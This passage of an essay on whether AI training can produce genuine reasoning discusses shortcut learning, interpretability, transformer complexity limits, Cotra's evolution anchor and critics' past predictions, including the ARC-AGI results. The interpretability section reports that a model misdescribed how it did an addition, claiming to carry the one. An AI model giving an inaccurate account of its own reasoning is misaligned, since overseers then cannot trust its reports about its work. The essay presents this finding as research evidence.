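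Language models show a similar pattern. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with the models of the time on three kinds of logic problem. Both did better on realistic versions of Wason's puzzle than on abstract ones. The believability of an argument's conclusion also affected how both judged its validity. This resemblance is some evidence that models reason as people do, but they may simply have picked up human habits from human writing.

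The best reply to Karnofsky is that people and models may make different kinds of mistakes. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that people often understand difficult sentences better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper. They infer that people already had the underlying knowledge, but limited memory or attention kept them from using it. A system that relied on a shortcut would not improve in this way, because it would only apply the same shortcut again.

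By 2019, researchers had found that language models used shortcuts. Bender and Koller describe two experiments on BERT, a Google model. Niven and Kao found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of arguments. When they added negated versions of the examples, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, its score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied partly on shared words to classify whether one sentence followed from another. On examples designed to make that strategy misleading, it scored well below chance. These failures look quite unlike those of a person running out of attention.

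But BERT could not reason for longer before answering. Models that can are fairer to compare with people, because experimenters can vary how long they reason. If their mistakes disappear with more time, those mistakes resemble human ones. If small changes in wording still cause the same mistakes despite the extra time, the reply to Karnofsky holds. That would matter for forecasts because a researcher who occasionally loses concentration can check the work the next day, while a system that relies on a hidden shortcut may repeat its error in every copy and every check. A different kind of check, such as running a program or an experiment, could still catch the error.

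### What researchers find inside models

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a network, so they can sometimes tell a shortcut from a general method before the shortcut fails. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a more readable approximation of the model from "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influenced each other on a given prompt. They then tested their explanations by suppressing or adding features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as expected.

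The researchers found that the model planned ahead when it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". So a model that produces one word at a time can still choose how a sentence will end and build towards it. They also found that the model used shared concepts across languages. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and opposites were active, and separate features determined the language of the answer.

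To add 36 and 59, the model combined two pathways, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that got the last digit right. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Combining the two pathways works, but the model's explanation of what it did was wrong, so a model's explanations are poor evidence of how it reasons.

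*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) reports a case in which a shortcut did cause trouble. The researchers trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, to see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. The law implied by its predictions made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used. The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without finding the general law, which also explains tides and falling apples. This difference in understanding matters for forecasting because a system that cannot get from orbits to forces would be much less useful for new science. However, the network was small and trained for one purpose, so its failure may not carry over to large general models.

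Language models represent words as long lists of numbers called embeddings, and related words have similar lists. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the embeddings of language models onto those of vision models closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from text alone. In principle, the octopus could use such a map and a vision model to draw a coconut without ever having seen one. The relations between words in text evidently resemble the relations between the things they describe. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether such a resemblance is enough for a model to represent the real world. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about that, but the resemblance helps explain how a text-only model could give good advice about objects it has never encountered.

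Lindsey and colleagues said their methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. They also traced a readable copy of the model, which may work differently from the original in places. Finding a shared concept inside a model does not show that the model will use it whenever it should. The evidence counts against the claim that models only match surface patterns, but it does not yet show how often a large model's reasoning is general enough to work on a new kind of problem.

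### Proofs that people do not understand

People who say that AI lacks understanding are sometimes talking about human understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued that mathematicians should rethink what they want from a proof. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could share them with others. A proof also let people check the result for themselves. A formal proof that only a computer can check may provide certainty without any of that insight, and they think a proof should be intelligible to people.

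Many mathematicians share the concern. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) expects them to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

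De Toffoli and Duede's argument does not make the AI system any less capable, though they may well be right about what mathematics is for. Whether people count a system's results as proofs does not affect its ability to settle famous open problems. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations that support the checking software said they had full confidence in the proof.

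Buzzard's own account of understanding is easier to connect with ability, because it describes things a system can either do or not do. He told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could work the result out again from its central idea. Someone who understands multiplication, for example, can tell without calculating that 131 times 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. If AI systems could produce proofs but never extract an idea from one and use it elsewhere, they would be worse at research, and a forecaster would have reason to expect later dates.

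Human understanding could also affect the forecast dates, because engineers, doctors or regulators may insist on understanding a discovery before they act on it. Its effects would then arrive only as fast as people can absorb it, which would slow the transformation of the economy even if trained models could do everything human reasoning does.

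## Theoretical limits on training, and the example of evolution

The second premise of the objection is that trial-and-error training cannot produce some necessary ability at any scale. Experiments cannot confirm this, but a mathematical proof could. Theorists have proved some limits on what neural networks can compute, and one group believes it has proved that training on data cannot feasibly produce human-like AI. The best evidence against the premise is that natural selection, which also works by trial and error, produced human reasoning.

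### Limits on answering in one step

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then produces one word-sized piece of text. A longer question gives each layer more to process but adds no layers. So if a problem takes a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, the network may run out of layers before it finishes.

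Suppose five numbered balls sit in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. The obvious way to find the final order is to follow the instructions one at a time, so a thousand instructions take a thousand steps. A network with forty layers would have to combine many instructions at once. Computer scientists strongly suspect that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

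*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of components that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Tracking the balls and checking whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets both seem to lie outside this class, though the proofs rely on standard but unproven conjectures about complexity. If the conjectures are true, the limits apply whatever values the parameters take, so training cannot remove them.

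This is the closest theory comes to establishing the second premise, and it fits the language models of 2020, which normally began answering at once. But it applies to a network of fixed size given longer and longer problems, and a deeper network can handle longer lists. Transformers can also avoid the limit by writing down intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought. Each piece of text the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so a model that writes a thousand pieces has put the problem through its layers a thousand times.

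How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the model gains little if the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or roughly ten steps for a thousand words. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track the balls, or imitate any other machine that has a fixed number of internal states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one piece of text for each step the machine takes.

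The proof uses a slightly idealised transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for that many steps is probably infeasible. But people face a similar constraint. Nobody can follow a thousand rearrangements at a glance, so a person who needs the answer works through them one by one, probably on paper.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about trained models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on the chain's contents, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling, however it was trained.

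They tested this by training small, four-layer transformers on essentially the ball problem, restricted to sixty of the 120 possible orders. Models that learned to write out the current order after each rearrangement solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased what these models had written, accuracy fell to chance, or one in sixty. Models that had never learned to write out the steps did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers could handle longer lists before failing.

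The same researchers erased the chains of larger, publicly available reasoning models working on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual pieces of text reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. These results are harder to interpret because nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems. A model that has learned to reason before answering may simply be bad at answering without reasoning first.

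All of this concerns what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, but training might not find those parameters. Training did find them for the small networks, on a task whose intermediate steps are easy to describe. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is part of a newer effort to prove results about training itself. No such proof covers anything as open-ended as scientific research, so theory neither guarantees nor rules out that training will find good reasoning there.

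### A proof that learning from people is intractable

A theorem about learning would bear on the premise more directly. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves as people do. The engineer can collect examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it.

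They make the task unrealistically easy. The examples contain no errors. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a program that does the job certainly exists. The program doesn't even have to be good. Suppose there are a thousand possible behaviours, and ten of them would be human-like in any given situation. Random guessing then succeeds 1% of the time, and the engineer's program has to do only slightly better. In symbols, a program A succeeds if

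Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones. The required advantage over guessing, ε(n), may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The engineer also needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of n. Their argument relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a stream of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe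 that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it on the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than a coin toss, the labels must be predictable, and if repeated attempts all failed, they almost certainly aren't. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible, so it cannot exist.

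Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that systems that appear to resemble one are "decoys". This conclusion is much stronger than the objection, whose proponents usually expect a fundamentally new approach to succeed. The theorem also covers new methods, so if it applied to human behaviour, there would be little point in waiting for a breakthrough in learning.

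Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof doesn't apply to the story of Dr. Ingenia. Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources scramble their answers with cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from all the sources it allows, which computer scientists already knew. A method could fail on scrambled data and still learn from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players nearly always follow the rules of chess.

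Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks neural networks already perform. The mathematics is unchanged if one replaces "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Recognising those photographs should then be intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The argument also implies that even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

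Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, so human behaviour does contain some of the unpredictable sources. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper to do this. If the data included what they wrote down, learning might become much easier. If the data left out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, but that would have no interesting implications for learning.

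A repaired proof would also have to account for the fact that every learning method favours some patterns over others. Image networks learn quickly from photographs partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. No method is best for every conceivable problem, but one may suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have found such a method, or to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

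His criticism seems decisive against the published proof. The conclusion is also hard to believe because language models produce plausible next words far more often than chance would. Their success can't refute a theorem about what happens as situations become ever more complex, but such a theorem also sets no particular limit on the situations people actually face. In any case, transformative AI need not be human-like.

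### Getting stuck in training

Another worry Cotra raises about her own forecast is that a network might be large enough to hold a transformative system, but every training run might get stuck before finding it. Training is like walking across a landscape where each location is one setting of the parameters and the height is the network's error. Gradient descent steps downhill, so it may end up in a shallow valley, called a local minimum, where every small step leads upwards even though a much deeper valley lies elsewhere.

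Cotra describes a case in which there are "astronomically many bad local minima" for every good solution, and any other technique that researchers could devise within a few years would also get stuck. More computation would allow longer runs and more starting points, but neither would help much if good solutions were rare enough. The strict form of the second premise would then be true in practice, even though a suitable network existed.

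Nobody has proved that transformative tasks have such a landscape, and Cotra doubted it because gradient descent had already achieved so much. She added that her framework implied the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which did not obviously conflict with what they could do. This is fairly weak support, because it is hard to compare a language model's capabilities with a bee's.

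The picture of a landscape may also make traps seem more common than they are. A walker can move in only a few directions, but a network with a billion parameters is at a local minimum only if the error rises in every direction around it. This is a reason for optimism but not a proof. Training can also become very slow without reaching a minimum, or settle on a shortcut that works well on the training data and badly elsewhere, as the language model BERT did when it relied on shared words.

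Cotra was more worried about the very compact networks of the genome anchor. She saw very little evidence that gradient descent could search through such designs, because a small change to one parameter might affect the whole system in complicated ways. Ordinary networks avoid this problem by having far more parameters, but they need more data.

### Natural selection as a very long training run

Natural selection can get stuck too, because it keeps changes that help an organism reproduce now and so can't easily pass through several generations of worse designs to reach a better one. The human eye, for example, still has nerve fibres running in front of its light sensors, which leaves a blind spot where they exit. Yet natural selection produced human reasoning, even though nothing in the process understood how reasoning works. Trial and error can therefore produce human reasoning at some scale.

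A critic can reply that evolution does not show that gradient descent would succeed, because evolution varies genomes instead of adjusting connections directly, and each genome builds a brain that then learns for years. But programmers can also write programs that copy, vary and select, and have done so for decades. If computers can reproduce whatever in brains makes reasoning possible, a large enough simulation of evolution should eventually produce it, and the critic would have to argue about how much computation that would take.

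Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of that cost. Animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. To estimate how much computation all their brains performed at any one time, she used nematodes, tiny worms that number about 10^21. One well-studied species has around 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that a typical worm performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. Together, the worms perform 10^25. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each add about 7 × 10^24, which is almost as much, but for nearly all of evolutionary history there were no people. The total is therefore

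10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Elsewhere in the report, Cotra puts the combined rate at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second. Over a full billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, that gives 9 × 10^40 FLOP, which rounds to the same answer. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is ten thousand times too high.

The larger number may come from a separate estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Erdil started with the energy Earth receives from the sun and the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. After large reductions for the inefficiency of real organisms and for energy that evolution never used, he arrived at 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt redid the calculation using the efficiency of the human body and of the human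 brain, and got 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP respectively. Both results are close to Cotra's figure, even though her estimate started from worms rather than sunlight.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have pointed out a problem with treating human evolution as typical. Everyone who wonders how intelligent life arose lives on a planet where it did. They would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded whether intelligent life arises on one planet in 10^20 or on every second planet. The fact that evolution produced intelligence here is therefore poor evidence about how likely it was to do so.

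Budgeting 10^41 FLOP for a rerun of evolution may be like estimating the cost of winning a lottery from the price of the winning ticket. If evolution fails to produce intelligent life on most planets, a single rerun would probably fail too. Success would still be possible, but it would be likely to take more compute, perhaps far more.

How much evolution's luck raises the estimate of the compute needed depends on what the luck consisted of. Researchers often model it as a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are k such steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the available time to the power k. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success about 64 times as likely, so one long run is far more likely to succeed than many short runs with the same total length.

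This limits the size of the correction. In the economist Robin Hanson's model, which has about six hard steps, one expanding civilisation appears for every 10^20 planets. Repeating evolution on 10^20 simulated planets would take 10^20 times as much compute. But a single run would become 10^20 times as likely to succeed if it were only about 2,000 times as long, since 2,000 to the sixth power is nearly 10^20. With three hard steps, it would have to be about five million times as long. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil used this kind of reasoning to conclude that luck probably adds no more than six powers of ten, which would raise the anchor to 10^47 FLOP.

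Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the hard steps are spread fairly evenly through the history of life on planets where they all occur, so the last one on Earth would have happened about 300 million years ago. Erdil argues that the abilities relevant to general intelligence appeared much later, within the last ten million years. If so, luck might explain why complex animals evolved, but not why some of them began to reason.

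This depends heavily on the model, as Ahuja and Schmidt note. The hard steps are evenly spread only on average, so the last one could have been recent. It is also debatable whether everything relevant is so new, because human reasoning uses memory, vision and learning, which are much older than apes. Crows and octopuses may be better evidence, because they became clever separately from our ancestors, and people would be here to ask the question even if those animals had not. Their cleverness suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to fairly flexible problem-solving did not take extraordinary luck, but it is weaker evidence about the further development of human reasoning, which happened only once.

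### What the evolution estimate leaves out

Cotra's figure covers the computation inside animals' brains but not the world those brains evolved in, with its weather, food, predators and rivals. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate this world as well, and that leaving it out could make the estimate too low by many powers of ten. Cotra generally expects running a model's environment to take much less computation than running the model. This is plainly true of a language model, whose environment is stored text, but much less obvious for a simulated world containing 10^21 worms.

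Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the compute needed to run some simulated worlds. Running the hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running an atmospheric simulator for as long would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. But one copy of Minecraft could not hold all the animals on Earth. Giving each worm its own copy would take about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, fifty million times as much as the worms' brains.

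A sensible simulation would presumably share one world among many animals. If the world used as much computation as the brains, the total would only double. That would provide about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, so each 10-metre by 10-metre plot would get about four times the computing power of the Minecraft machine. Nobody knows whether that is enough detail for intelligence to evolve. The blogger Meandering Moose estimated that simulating evolution down to the level of molecules would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even that is too low, because it allows only one FLOP per atom per second.

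Other corrections would lower the estimate. Cotra notes that animal populations are as large as their surroundings can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still die in a flood, and researchers could select for the abilities they want much more directly. She left these reductions out of the estimate, partly to offset computation that she had also ignored, such as simulating the DNA of early animals with hardly any neurons.

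*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a problem that more compute would not solve. A program that searches for a good design needs a description of the designs it may try. Evolution's search included brains with elaborate feedback loops whose wiring changes as the animal grows. Nobody knows how to describe a set of designs that includes one capable of general intelligence and that a program could search efficiently, so someone could have 10^41 FLOP available and still not know what program to run.

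This limits what we can infer from evolution about the methods of 2020. Evolution shows that some process of trial and error can produce human reasoning, but not that researchers already know how to set one up. Researchers do have some advantages over evolution, though, because they can study finished brains and train models on text in which people have written down much of their reasoning.

Even if the simulation would work, nobody could pay for it. At 2020 prices, 10^41 FLOP would have cost about a trillion trillion dollars. At the growth rates in the earlier rough calculation, effective compute would reach that level around 2059, but only if spending on a single training run kept doubling until it exceeded $100 trillion, roughly what the world now produces in a year. Cotra's forecast caps spending far below that. A critic can therefore accept that evolution shows training could work in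 principle and still expect it to remain too expensive for most of the century.

Evolution can be used to argue that an affordable training run would be enough only if gradient descent is much more efficient than natural selection. Cotra argues that it is, at least for some abilities. AlphaStar's training run used about 10^23 FLOP, which by her estimate is less than animal brains together perform in a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, probably something like tiny jellyfish, but it reached professional level at StarCraft. Machines had also learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution needed to produce those abilities.

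The comparison favors AlphaStar, because StarCraft has fixed rules and a clear score, while even a jellyfish has to find food and reproduce in an open sea. But that difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap of about eighteen orders of magnitude between AlphaStar's training run and evolution. Gradient descent is probably far more efficient than natural selection at learning skills that people can score quickly. Evolution is weak evidence about whether the same is true of the reasoning that science requires.

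## Past predictions of what AI could not do

Karnofsky discounts the objection partly because he felt "underwhelmed" by the record of the people who had made it. He didn't think they had described true reasoning well enough to predict which tasks would prove difficult for AI. Advance predictions matter because critics can explain almost any AI failure afterwards as a sign of a deep limit. But critics have made such predictions several times since 1965, and some did better than Karnofsky suggests.

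### Dreyfus against the programs of 1965

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Most AI programs at the time followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols, an approach now called symbolic AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared claims like Simon's with the results. A chess program by Simon and two colleagues had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered AI's clearest failure.

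Dreyfus also predicted how well computers would do on different kinds of tasks. He expected them to do well where meaning doesn't matter, as in learning nonsense syllables, and where the rules are simple and exact, as in noughts and crosses. He expected limited progress on chess, go and other formal problems with too many possibilities to check, and no progress on everyday activities that depend on context, such as translating ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted patterns.

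Dreyfus thought people manage activities such as chess by tolerating ambiguity. A chess player defines "danger" only as precisely as the position requires. A programmer who tried to define it completely would have to mention more and more of the board, until the definitions became circular. Dreyfus concluded that progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example.

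Much of Dreyfus's criticism held up for decades. Simon's chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Programs built on hand-written rules never became good at recognising ordinary objects in photographs, and neural networks took over that task after 2012. Dreyfus had therefore identified a real weakness in the methods of his day about 47 years before researchers overcame it.

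Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, though. He thought they could not cope with ambiguity, but modern neural networks run on them. He quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and whose parts had no simple, easily described functions. This describes a neural network fairly well, but a digital computer can simulate one. Dreyfus had mistaken a limit on how people programmed the machines for a limit on the machines. Chess fits his account even less well, because Deep Blue won largely by searching an enormous number of positions.

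Dreyfus's criticism of the AI methods of 1965 is the best precedent for the objection. Those methods were inadequate, and the different approach that was needed took longer to succeed than the thirty-two years between Bio Anchors and its median date. However, Dreyfus gave no date, so his being right about the methods doesn't show that critics can tell how long a limit will last.

### The prompts that defeated GPT-3

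Early in 2020 Marcus published simple questions that GPT-2 answered badly. GPT-3 appeared a few months later. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 answered all of the same questions well, including how many cookies are on two plates with one cookie each.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, and described the results in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one example, a thirsty person accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

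Marcus and Davis explain in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that OpenAI had refused to give them access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran their tests. The colleague ran most of the prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) report 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests based on about 80 examples.

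Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult and dropped any that a text game powered by a version of GPT-3 already answered sensibly, so these totals don't show how often GPT-3 failed in general. Their results were good evidence that GPT-3 made mistakes few people would make, but not that larger models would keep making them.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the published prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and used its progress to argue that AI was on a clear path to human-level ability. Marcus replied that what mattered was whether models still made the same kind of mistake, not whether they still failed on particular strings of words. This is reasonable, since a developer can fix a published example without fixing the underlying problem. But it also means that a list of failures is weak evidence about future models unless it comes with a way to produce new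 examples.

### Alexander's bet on pictures

That month, Alexander also made a bet about image models. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a complicated description but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting the lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. Alexander expected better models to master compositionality, the ability to put parts together correctly, within months, as he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). A reader named Vitor thought compositionality required an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it would be as hard as building human-level AI.

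Alexander and an opponent bet $100 on five image prompts. One described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

DALL-E 2 had managed none of the five. Three months later Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three, but graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted only one. In January 2024 the graders accepted two from DALL-E 3. Alexander judged that Imagen 3 got three right in late 2024, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four. GPT-4o then got all five right on the first try, and the writer Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed that Alexander had won.

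Allowing ten tries per prompt made the bet easier to win than it sounds, and even a fairly unreliable model could have won. If the tries are independent, a model that draws each prompt correctly only one time in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one correct picture in ten tries, and about a 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better than the bet required.

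The bet also did not settle what had solved the problem. According to Surge AI, Alexander expected bigger models of much the same kind to be enough, while Marcus thought failures like these called for fundamentally new approaches. GPT-4o generates images differently from DALL-E 2, as part of a model that also handles language, so its success does not show that a larger DALL-E 2 would have succeeded.

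Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, but he did not concede that image models had mastered compositionality. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years and might have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. It succeeded with another new prompt, for a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Alexander found that it still failed on a prompt for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven carrying a key.

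GPT-4o had evidently learned something that applied to new scenes, but not reliably to crowded or strange ones. Alexander compared its failures to those of a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He expected models to overcome them by drawing one part at a time and checking the request as they went. Marcus predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

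### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests so that memorising answers would be little help. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions. Players must discover what their actions do and what counts as winning.

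| Version | Launch | Human results | Best AI score around launch | High score since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 97% and 98% for two testers | About 20%, in a 2020 contest | 87.5%, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved every task | Below 5% | 91.25%, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | People solved every game | 0.51% | 100%, December 2026, with a special set-up |

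People's abilities vary more than the human results suggest. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that on the first version of ARC-AGI, the two testers scored far higher than 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 64% on a public set of tasks. For the second version, about nine or ten people tried each task, and a task was included if two of them solved it within two attempts. A human score of 100% therefore describes what a group can solve collectively, and an ordinary person working alone would usually score lower.

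Critics had their clearest success with the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% four years later, so several years of larger training runs had made little difference. Chollet had been right about the older models for five years when OpenAI's o3, which he saw as a break with older methods, scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with much more computation.

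The second version did not last as long. IntuitionLabs reports that no system scored above 5% in early 2025, and that GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 54% that December. The 2025 competition limited how much computation teams could use, and its best entry scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target in December 2026 on tasks the organisers had kept hidden, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%.

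A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions among people who finished, so it excludes those who gave up.

Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers expected that even when an AI system solved a game, it might need many more actions than a person, and that this would remain a dividing line between people and AI. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize acknowledged its mistake and noted that the prediction still holds for brute-force methods.

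Much of the original gap may have come from the conditions of the test. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The low scores partly reflected how much the models were allowed to remember, so they did not prove that the models could not reason about new situations.

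GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December with OpenAI's own system for managing memory, but 70.3% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too. A forecaster might care more about the 100% score, because a company that wants to automate research can give its models whatever memory system works best.

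### Where the doubters were right

Some doubts about AI have lasted much longer than particular tests. In 2022 Marcus argued that more training data alone would not fix language models' reasoning or stop them from making things up. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, but models in 2026 still sometimes fabricate facts. They can also be inconsistent on questions that people find easy, as Google's Humanity's First Exam showed in November 2026. Marcus was right that scale would not quickly remove the problem, though some unreliable systems can still be useful for research.

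Optimists have also been badly wrong about dates. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Critics who thought such dates far too early were right, though driverless taxis later began carrying passengers in several American cities. Forecasters made a smaller mistake of this kind about Alexander's bet. The combined forecast for Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but no model won that year.

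Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is a better test of critics' foresight than most, because it specifies difficult tasks and ends in 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Marcus has been right so far, with a year left in the bet.

### Whether the objection fails or the tests do

Alexander concludes from this history that better pattern-matching has achieved everything people said would need "real understanding". Marcus concludes that once a test becomes famous, developers train for it, and it stops measuring the ability that made it interesting.

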